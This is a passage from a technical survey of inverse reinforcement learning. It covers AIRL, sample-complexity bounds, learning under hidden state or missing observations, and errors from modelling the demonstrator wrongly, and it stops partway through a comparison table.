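Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end of training. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), uses the learner's own action probabilities:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The network learns $f$, while $\pi(a \mid s)$ comes from the current policy. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$. Averaged over the policy's actions, $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy bonus, so training the policy is an ordinary maximum-entropy problem with reward $f$.

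After training, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $e^{f(s,a)} = \pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the log-policy reward, which transfers no better than a copied policy.

To get a reward that does transfer, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are separate learned functions. In the two-state example, fitting this expression to the log-probabilities makes both $h$ and $g$ exactly 1 higher in B than in A, which matches the true differences in value and reward. If $g$ could also depend on the action, it could fit the log-probabilities without $h$, and the split would not separate reward from value.

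Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, training finds the optimal $f$, and chains of links connect all the states. Cao and colleagues also require the last condition.

They also state a more general theorem, which does not require deterministic dynamics and which Cao and colleagues criticised. The problem appears in a variation on the two-state example where either action, in either state, leads to A or B with equal probability. The states are linked, but the actions have identical effects, so a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses between them at random, and every state-only reward explains this behaviour.

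When the dynamics are random, there is also generally no choice of $g$ and $h$ that lets the discriminator fit exactly. Once the learner has matched the demonstrator, $f$ should equal $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ regardless of which next state followed. But $f$ has the form $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, which changes with the next state unless $h$ is the same for all the possible outcomes. The proof therefore no longer guarantees that $g$ is the true reward.

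Like GenPQR, AIRL needs a demonstrator who varies their actions. The *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* documentation page for the imitation software library lists a stochastic expert policy as a requirement. This requirement rules out perfectly consistent demonstrators, including the optimal controllers that engineers often use to produce test data.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

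Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment, then using it to train a new policy in another. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the version with state-only rewards recovered the true reward and produced optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed. The version with action-dependent rewards did only slightly better than acting at random.

In a maze, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right around it during the test. The agent reached the goal consistently only with AIRL's state-only reward. The other rewards led it along the old route, which was now blocked.

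In the hardest test, the researchers learned a reward from an intact simulated ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs.

| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −41.4 |
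| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, copied without retraining | −58.8 |

Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal, but in this test the policy trained on the state-only reward scored only 41% as high as the one trained on the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because GAIL's policy was not trained on the damaged body, while AIRL's learner was retrained from scratch. The comparison between the two AIRL rewards is fairer, and it supports the argument for removing actions from the reward.

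In these continuous tasks, $g$ was a linear function, and only the shaping term was a neural network. The theorem assumes that $f$ is correct everywhere, but the maze demonstrations passed on the left, and the test also required a sensible reward on the right. Using a linear $g$ probably helped, because a flexible network could have assigned almost any value there.

The earlier adversarial method in the table applies a discriminator to whole trajectories, following a proposal by Finn and others. It did poorly even without a change of environment, scoring 461 on the ordinary ant against AIRL's 1,239. Fu and colleagues found that it overfitted easily. Their 50 demonstrations give a trajectory-level discriminator only 50 positive examples, while AIRL can use each recorded step as an example.

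For plain imitation, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered the half-cheetah score from 1,840 to 892, probably because the reward could no longer depend on how much effort an action took.

Adversarial training can also produce a reward that works only with the policy it was trained alongside. As the policy improves, its early mistakes disappear from the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator may stop penalising them. The reward then gives poor guidance to a new policy that starts from scratch. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

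### Learned measures of progress in manipulation

Recent robot manipulation methods often learn to estimate task progress instead of inferring a reward from behaviour. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three uses for these estimates: providing rewards for reinforcement learning, giving some demonstrations more weight in imitation learning, and identifying when a person should correct the robot. The paper distinguishes this approach from IRL because the estimate scores progress directly and doesn't require the robot to act like the demonstrator.

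Progress estimates avoid much of the ambiguity of IRL because people define the scale. Wang and colleagues divide each task into stages, such as grasping, scanning and placing a medicine bottle, and assign each stage a fixed share of total progress. Progress rises steadily within a stage, falls during a marked error, then rises again. Suppose a stage covers progress from 0.4 to 0.6 over 100 frames, and the robot fumbles from frame 50 to frame 70. The target rises to 0.5, drops to 0.46 during the error, then climbs more steeply to reach 0.6 by frame 100. A neural network learns to predict these targets from camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction.

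If progress depends only on the state, adding a reward for each change in progress to the reward for finishing the task is potential-based shaping without discounting. It can therefore speed up learning without changing the best behaviour.

The dataset contains 3,156 recordings, or about 15.7 hours of robot operation. All end in success, but some include mistakes and recoveries. Wang and colleagues report that their estimator tracks progress more accurately and consistently than SARM, an earlier method. They also say several earlier papers found that visual progress estimates improved robot learning. But their comparison measures the quality of the estimates, so it does not show how much better a robot would perform with these estimates than by copying the demonstrations.

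## How many demonstrations and transitions are needed

Ho and Ermon's simulated ant learned to run from few demonstrations, but it also collected millions of transitions of its own. A transition is a record of a state, an action and the next state. Demonstrations show what the demonstrator does, while transitions show where actions lead and don't have to come from the demonstrator.

A formula for the feasible reward set shows what each kind of data contributes. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it for tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$. A reward makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when some values $V_h$ and some non-negative penalties $A_h$ give

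$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{demonstrator never takes } a \text{ in } s\}$$

at every step $h$. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping, and the learner needs transitions to compute them. The last term penalises actions that the demonstrator avoids, and finding out which actions those are takes demonstrations.

If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, one visit reveals that action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier theory on sample sizes relied on such perfectly rational demonstrators. The number of trajectories needed then depends on how long it takes to observe every state the demonstrator can visit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance of missing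 one by $|S|(1-p)^N$, where $|S|$ is the number of these states, $N$ is the number of trajectories and $p$ is the chance that a trajectory includes the least-visited state. With 100 states and $p$ at 1%, about 760 trajectories are enough to observe every state with 95% confidence. If $p$ is 0.1%, it takes ten times as many.

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more per state, but the learner needs more visits to estimate how often it chooses each action. In the two-state example, the demonstrator heads for B 62% of the time. After about 360 recorded choices, the learner's estimate of that rate is within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the reward depends only on the state, this puts the difference in reward between B and A between 0.6 and 1.4 (the true difference is 1). Narrowing that range tenfold takes about 36,000 choices.

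When the aim is only to imitate, the number of demonstrations needed also depends on whether the demonstrator randomises. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) cites lower bounds by Foster and colleagues on the number needed to bring the loss in return down to $\epsilon$. These bounds grow as $1/\epsilon$ for deterministic demonstrators and $1/\epsilon^2$ for those who randomise.

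### Finding one reward that works

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) considers a learner that already knows the demonstrator's policy and estimates the dynamics from samples. The learner has to find a state-only reward, not necessarily the demonstrator's own, under which that policy is optimal in the true environment.

They assume that some reward, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, gives the demonstrator's action an advantage of at least $\beta$ over every alternative in every state. The algorithm looks for the smallest reward that gives a clear advantage under the estimated dynamics. If estimation errors change the coefficients in Ng and Russell's inequalities by at most $\beta/2$, the reward also works under the true dynamics. For $n$ states, $k$ actions and a failure probability of at most $\delta$,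 it is enough to have

$$\frac{64\,\big(1+\gamma(n-1)\big)^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha\,\beta^2}\;\log\frac{4nk}{\delta}$$

samples, where $\alpha$ is the lowest probability of moving from the starting state to any given state in a single step.

Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order $n^2\log(nk)$. The $n^2$ arises because predicting several steps ahead means multiplying transition matrices, and each entry of a product sums $n$ terms, each with its own error. The individual probabilities must therefore be about $n$ times more accurate, which takes about $n^2$ times as many samples because sampling errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples.

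The formula can require far more samples than the summary suggests. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 million at 0.99. For any fixed first action, the probabilities of reaching the $n$ states add up to 1, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/n$, and the dependence on $\alpha$ contributes a third factor of $n$. Even in the two-state example, where $\beta$ is 1, the formula gives about 27,000 samples with $\alpha$ at one half and 95% confidence.

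The margin $\beta$ matters most when it is close to zero. If non-zero rewards can at best make the demonstrator's action tie with another, a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can make the demonstrator look suboptimal under every non-zero reward. No finite number of samples then guarantees a correct answer.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that some problems of this kind require on the order of $n\log n$ samples. They construct a large family of two-action problems. The demonstrator's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action's transition probabilities differ slightly between problems. Each problem has a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior only in that problem, so picking the right reward requires identifying which problem generated the data. Fano's inequality limits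 how reliably anyone can do this when each sample carries little information. The upper and lower bounds still differ by roughly a factor of $n$.

### Recovering the whole feasible set

Metelli and colleagues want the learner to recover every reward that explains the behaviour. With rewards between −1 and 1, each feasible reward must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most $\epsilon$ at every state, action and step, and the reverse must also hold. The learner knows the policy and can sample any action in any state, so the count covers only transitions. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that in the worst case any method needs on average at least

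$$\frac{H^3 S A}{1024\,\epsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta + \frac{S}{5}\right)$$

transitions. (If the dynamics are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ and 1024 becomes 512.)

The number of states appears twice, once outside the brackets and once inside. With a failure probability of 1%, doubling the states has the following effect on the bound:

| Number of states | Increase in the bound |
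|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 2.9 times |
| 100 to 200 | 3.8 times |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 4.0 times |

For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 7 million transitions. For 200 states it is about 26 million.

The factor outside the brackets arises because the learner has to study every state, and the one inside comes from requiring accuracy for all rewards at once. Suppose an action leads to 100 next states with equal probability, and the learner observes it 10,000 times. If half the next states have a value of +1 and the rest −1, the estimated average value is typically wrong by about 0.008, because most of the errors in the individual probabilities cancel. But the feasible set includes rewards for every possible pattern of values, including the one that assigns +1 wherever the learner overestimated the probability and −1 wherever it underestimated it. With that pattern,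 the errors all add up, to about 0.08. Reducing this to 0.008 would take 100 times as many observations, a factor equal to the number of next states.

Metelli and colleagues note that a 2021 analysis, which measured accuracy against a reference reward instead of the worst one, had no such factor. They also show that sampling every action equally often in every state and at every step matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. This result describes how the requirement grows but doesn't determine its size, because the leading constants are 8 in the upper bound and 1/1024 in the lower one, and the two bounds can therefore differ by a factor of thousands.

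Assuming that the reward depends only on the state helps identify it, but can make the set of compatible rewards very sensitive to errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose one action leads to state X with probability 51% and to Y otherwise, while the other leads to each with probability 50%. If the demonstrator takes the first action, X must be at least as good as Y. A learner that estimates the 51% as 49% concludes that Y is at least as good as X, and ruling out this error takes more samples the closer the true probability is to 50%. If the reward can also depend on the action, a small bonus for the first action makes up for the error, so the set hardly changes. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps when they narrow the set by requiring the reward to be the same at every step or to favor the demonstrator's actions by a minimum margin.

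### Coverage and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose where to sample. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, redefine the feasible set to reflect what can be learned from such data. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study the same setting, with states from any policy and actions from the demonstrator.

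Their algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers the estimated reward where data are scarce. With high probability, the estimate then never exceeds the corresponding true reward. Suppose a good policy's value under the estimate is also within $\epsilon$ of its true value. A learner that plans with the estimate finds a policy whose estimated value is at least as high as the good policy's, and whose true value is at least as high as its estimated value. The learner therefore loses at most $\epsilon$ relative to the good policy. Errors in situations that neither policy would reach don't affect this result.

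This argument requires much weaker coverage than accuracy in every state would, because the data only have to cover the states and actions of the policy the learner wants to evaluate. The number of episodes needed grows with a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often a situation arises under that policy than in the data. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 100. The mismatch disappears when the learner evaluates the demonstrator's own policy on the demonstrator's own data, but in that case copying the demonstrator would be enough.

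Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning "in a certain sense". They mean that the required data grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and that techniques from ordinary offline learning carry over with little change. The two problems may still need different amounts of data. The guarantee also concerns rewards for given values and penalties, so the learner cannot use it to identify the demonstrator's reward.

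### Large state spaces

A factor of $S$ makes the number of samples needed impractically large when the states are camera images or joint angles. Ordinary reinforcement learning can often avoid this factor by assuming a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even under this assumption, the number of demonstrated actions needed to learn the feasible set grows in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state.

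Suppose a task lasts one step and has a million equally likely states. Each state offers the same two actions, and the features depend only on the action. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, the first action must be at least as good as the second. But if they take the second in even one state and the first everywhere else, the two must be equally good, and rewards that prefer the first are no longer feasible. The learner therefore has to check nearly all the states. If it already knows the demonstrator's policy, it doesn't have to check them, and the number of exploration episodes it needs depends on $d$ instead of $S$.

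Lazzati and colleagues respond by changing the target. They score each reward by how much the demonstrator would lose under it compared with the best policy:

$$C(r) = \max_\pi J^\pi(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

where $J^\pi(r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The feasible set contains only the rewards with a score of exactly zero. The learner now has to estimate the score to within $\epsilon$ and accept rewards below a chosen threshold. In the example with a million states, one exception adds at most a millionth of the gap between the two actions to the score, so missing it hardly matters.

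In their example, a person eats a muffin. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for cake and −1 for soup.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Prefers soup, dislikes the rest | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slightly prefers soup, dislikes cake | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three. The first rightly scores much better than the second, but the third scores as well as the first despite being badly wrong about cake and soup. The person only ever ate the muffin, so no amount of data of this kind would distinguish the first from the third.

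Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment without using the demonstrations. For each candidate reward, it then estimates the best possible return from the exploration data and the demonstrator's return from the demonstrations. The sufficient numbers, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, show the two data needs separately. They apply when the learner must be able to score any reward in the class:

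| Setting | Demonstrated trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, any reward | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right)$ |
| Finite states, linear reward | $\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right)$ |
| Linear MDP | $\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right)$ |

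If the reward is linear, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the number of states, as in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The number of transitions needed for exploration is also independent of the number of states only if the dynamics are linear too.

With finite states, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can explore with fewer episodes, up to logarithmic factors. If there are only a few candidate rewards to score, the $S$ in the brackets drops out. If the learner must be ready for any reward, the rate matches that of reward-free exploration, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the learner explores first and receives the reward afterwards. This answers Zhao and colleagues' question more precisely by showing that, in the worst case, IRL needs as much exploration as preparing for every possible task.

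CATY-IRL only evaluates rewards that someone supplies, and the work is purely theoretical. Lazzati and colleagues also acknowledge that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real applications.

### The fast rate for linear rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume the learner knows the dynamics, so they count only demonstrations. They fit a linear reward using the min-max form of maximum-entropy IRL, which is convex. With $n$ demonstrated trajectories, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. The excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted model predicts whole trajectories than the best model in the class, also falls in proportion to $1/n$. Earlier bounds on this excess fell only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

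In the proof, the best reward is the one that minimizes the loss. The demonstrations enter the loss only through their average feature totals, so sampling error changes the slope of the loss by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ but doesn't change its curvature. This shifts the minimum by a distance that is also proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the extra loss is proportional to $1/n$. The technical part of the proof is showing that the curvature doesn't change too quickly between the true minimum and the estimated one.

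In the earlier example, 88% of drivers choose a 10-minute road and 12% choose a 12-minute one. The true weight is −1 per minute, and the curvature is the variance of travel time, 0.42. With 100 trips, the fitted weight is typically wrong by about 0.15, and the average extra loss is about 0.005. With 400 trips, the error is about 0.08 and the extra loss is 0.00125.

Now suppose the slower road takes 20 minutes. A driver with the same weight would choose it about once in 22,000 trips, and the curvature is only 0.0045. In 100 trips, the driver probably never takes the slower road, so the learner sets the weight as far below zero as its limits allow. The $1/n$ rate does not yet apply, because the theorem requires a minimum number of demonstrations. This minimum increases as the smallest curvature or the temperature falls. With random dynamics, the general bound on it can also grow with the square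 of the number of steps.

The rate also has a hidden dependence on an effective dimension. When the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the model, this dimension equals the number of features times the temperature, and a matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the effective dimension can be much larger.

An earlier guarantee for the weights required uniform state coverage, meaning that the demonstrator visits every state often enough. The new result instead requires that every change in the weights affects the behaviour. A demonstrator can therefore avoid most states as long as their choices still reveal each weight. A shaping term among the features would violate this condition, and the guarantee would then cover only the identifiable combinations of weights.

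Behavioural cloning achieves the same rate when the log of the policy is linear, up to a constant in each state, in a similar number of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that IRL has the statistical advantage when the reward is simple but the policy is complex, as with a driver who cares only about time and distance but needs a different turn at every junction.

### Rewards without a fixed list of features

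Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of a linear reward. They use one long trajectory of $N$ steps from a soft-optimal demonstrator. They estimate the policy by maximum likelihood, then choose the reward that has the smallest mean square over the demonstrator's states and actions among all those that explain the policy.

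Choosing this reward amounts to projecting the logarithm of the policy at right angles onto a smaller space. Such a projection never makes an error larger, so the reward is about as accurate as the log-policy. If the demonstrator's action values are smooth functions of $D$ state variables, with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives that exist), the average squared error falls at a rate of about

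$$\left(\frac{\lambda^2 |A|\,\tau}{N}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature and $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly how many steps the process takes to forget where it started. A long recording that mixes slowly contains little independent information. A lower bound has the same dependence on $N$, apart from logarithmic factors.

Because of the exponent, reducing the error takes much more data when there are many state variables. With $\beta = 2$, halving the squared error takes about 3 times as much data for two state variables, 4 times for four, and 32 times for the 16 variables of an eight-joint arm. The hidden constants also grow when some actions are very unlikely, for the same reason that such actions are a problem for GenPQR.

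These rates describe convergence to the chosen reward, which may not be the demonstrator's. In the two-state example, the chosen reward is the same one that IQ-Learn's light penalty selects, so it also fails after the swap. The error is averaged over the demonstrator's states and actions, so it can be small even when the reward is badly wrong in places the demonstrator never goes.

The rates above apply when the learner does the projection exactly, which requires the true dynamics. Belomestny and colleagues also give a version that estimates the dynamics from the recording, using a limited set of basis functions. The bound on the resulting approximation error contains a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at a discount factor of 0.99.

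## What fails when the state is hidden or the demonstrator is modelled wrongly

The guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator sees the state, that the records contain what the demonstrator saw, and that the demonstrator chooses actions as the algorithm's model specifies. When one of these assumptions fails, more data usually doesn't help and instead makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

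### When the demonstrator cannot see the state

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example no longer knows whether they are in A or B. Both are equally likely at the start, and a sensor reports the correct state 80% of the time. The demonstrator wants to be in B, so they stay if the sensor reports B and switch if it reports A. Whichever state they start in, their first action heads for B 80% of the time.

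An observer who knows the true state, and assumes the demonstrator knows it too, will misread this behaviour. If the observer thinks the demonstrator never errs, they will infer from the use of both actions in A that the two are equally good, and so that A and B have the same reward. If the observer assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator with a temperature of 1, the same choices imply that B's reward is 2.77 higher than A's. With a sensor that is right 95% of the time, the estimate would be 5.89. The true difference is 1 in every case, so the estimate reflects the sensor's accuracy rather than what the demonstrator wants.

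A better observer models what the demonstrator believes. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability $O(z \mid s',a)$ of observing $z$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The demonstrator's belief $b$ gives a probability to each state, and Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

$$b'(s') \propto O(z \mid s',a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

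In the example, a demonstrator who reads B, stays, and reads B again becomes 94% sure of being in B. The belief summarises everything the demonstrator has seen, so planning in a POMDP amounts to planning in an MDP whose states are beliefs. Those beliefs form a continuum, and with 100 hidden states each one takes 99 numbers to specify. Working with histories instead is no easier, because four actions and two observations allow more than a billion histories after ten steps.

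Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Planning in an ordinary MDP takes polynomial time. For an infinite horizon, Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that exact POMDP planning is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. An IRL method that solves this planning problem repeatedly therefore has to approximate the solution.

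Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extend the early IRL algorithms to this setting. They assume that the learner knows the POMDP and that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy for it. In their first case, the learner also knows that policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. The learner can then compute the controller's value for a given reward by solving only a system of linear equations, with one unknown for each pair of node and state.

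Checking that the controller is optimal is harder. Ng and Russell's inequalities compare the demonstrator's action with every alternative. Here, each option is an action plus a choice of next node for every possible observation. With 3 actions, 5 nodes and 2 observations, there are 75 options at each node. With 10 observations there are about 29 million, and the demonstrator's option has to be at least as good as the others at every belief the demonstrator might hold at that node. Choi and Kim use classical results about POMDPs to make the problem manageable.

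In the second case, the learner has only the demonstrator's recorded actions and observations, and the algorithms compare the demonstrator with the policies found so far, much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithms do. Choi and Kim tested their methods on standard benchmark POMDPs, which are far smaller than the road networks in route-choice studies.

One motivating example is a telephone dialogue system, whose designers must balance successful calls against the effort of gathering information. Asking a caller to repeat a request does not change what the caller wants, so an observer who assumes that the system already knows the request would have to conclude that asking is rewarding in itself.

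Choi and Kim's learner receives the same observations as the demonstrator, so it can reconstruct the demonstrator's beliefs. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* allows the two to have different information.

### When the records leave out what the demonstrator saw

A demonstrator may see everything relevant while the learner's records omit some of it. Suppose a driver chooses each morning between a river road that takes 10 minutes and a hill road that takes 12. The driver is soft-optimal, and each minute of travel has a reward of -1. On 40% of mornings the river road is icy. The driver sees the ice before choosing and considers it as bad as 10 extra minutes of travel. The records contain the route and travel time, but not whether the river road was icy.

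| Morning | Driver takes river road | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (60%) | 88% | 53% |
| Icy (40%) | 0.03% | 53% |

A learner given the correct weight on travel time will infer that the driver dislikes the river road itself, by the equivalent of 1.9 minutes. A learner with travel time as its only feature will infer that the driver hardly cares about time, with a weight of 0.06 per minute. Both rewards fit the overall frequencies perfectly. Both also make the river road the best route by a small margin, so a planner that always picks the best route would take it every day, even when it is icy.

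Economists' independent payoff shocks do no such harm, but ice affects one road, on many mornings, by a large amount.

Occlusion is a different kind of gap, where the learner loses sight of the demonstrator part of the time. Bogert and Doshi studied this in 2014 with a robot that had to slip past patrolling robots while seeing only part of their route. A learner that knows the dynamics can average over what might have happened in the gap. Suppose a record of the two-state example shows A at the first step and B at the third, with the second step missing. A soft-optimal demonstrator heads for B 62% of the time, so the route through A has a probability of 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.24 and the route through B has 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38. The learner counts the missing state as B with a weight of 62%, refits the reward, recomputes the weight and repeats. This works because the learner knows that a state is missing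 and what it could have been, whereas nothing in the driver's records suggests that ice exists.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much relevant information a dataset might lack. In its example, hospital doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but nobody records blood pressure. Standard IRL would infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, whereas someone who trusts the doctors would suspect that a measurement is missing.

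Benac and colleagues take the second view and look for the smallest change to the reward that makes the recorded actions look nearly optimal. For patient $n$ with recorded state $x$, the reward becomes

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

The function $\bar r$ is the same for all patients, while the coefficients $z_n$ are specific to one patient. Each $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is a bump centred on $\mu_k$ in the space of recorded states. The algorithm first fits $\bar r$ alone, as ordinary IRL would. It then holds $\bar r$ fixed and fits the coefficients, with a penalty on their size. The average total size of the coefficients measures how much information may be missing.

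The tests were on navigation tasks with hidden instructions and on records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. The navigation figures cover only the regions where the hidden instructions matter.

| Task and available information | Actions matched, ordinary IRL | Actions matched, with coefficients | Average size of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
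| Navigation, two choices, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

The size of the coefficients makes sense. It is about the same for one choice as for two choices that depend on a single hidden variable, and it more than doubles with two hidden variables. Adding weak predictors to the medical records hardly changes it, while adding the useful measurements cuts it by more than half.

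The matching percentages are less informative because the method fits each patient's coefficients to that patient's own treatments. It uses up to 120 coefficients per patient in the intensive-care data, so a close match does not show that it could predict treatment for anyone else. Benac and colleagues compare its 90% match favourably with 50% to 60% for earlier methods on the same task, but for this reason the comparison probably means little. The method also cannot distinguish a missing measurement from disagreement between two doctors about the same patient, because it assumes that all doctors act nearly optimally for a shared reward.

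### False beliefs, procrastination and long plans

Human behaviour departs from the usual models in other ways too. In a 2017 essay later republished on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans sort the resulting errors by whether the observer misunderstands the person's available actions, information or long-term plans.

If an observer thinks someone could have taken an action that was impossible, the observer may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. Misjudging what the person knew has similar effects. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password appears to enjoy resetting it if the observer assumes they remember it. A POMDP can model forgetting, but only awkwardly, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

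Steinhardt and Evans also simulate IRL on a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this. Suppose a delay of $d$ days divides a cost or benefit by $1+d$, the work costs 1, and a reward of 2.5 arrives the day after she does it. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. The next morning she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day she chooses between 0.25 and nothing, so she does the work.

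A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. In the simulation, Alice puts it off for days before doing it. After six days, an IRL model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does it, the model attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly its original value. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

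Long plans can also mislead a learner that selects models by predictive accuracy. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes their goal can predict all of them, but it falls below 99% if it gets just a few details wrong. The learner would then choose the first model, which is completely wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on the goal, although this requires some idea of which those are.

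Behaviour alone does not separate a demonstrator's biases from the reward, which makes it hard to learn both together. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both from one dataset. Known biases are less of a problem. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that an observer who knows how a demonstrator is irrational can sometimes learn more from them than from an optimal one.

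### Which modelling errors do no harm

Some wrong models of the demonstrator still lead to a usable reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which ones do, assuming unlimited data. They ask whether a learner that fits the observed policy perfectly under a wrong model is guaranteed to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, one that ranks all policies in the same order.

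Their results cover optimal demonstrators, soft-optimal ones and the action-based model from route choice, which they call Boltzmann-rational.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and even the correct model doesn't determine the ranking |
| Action-based | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
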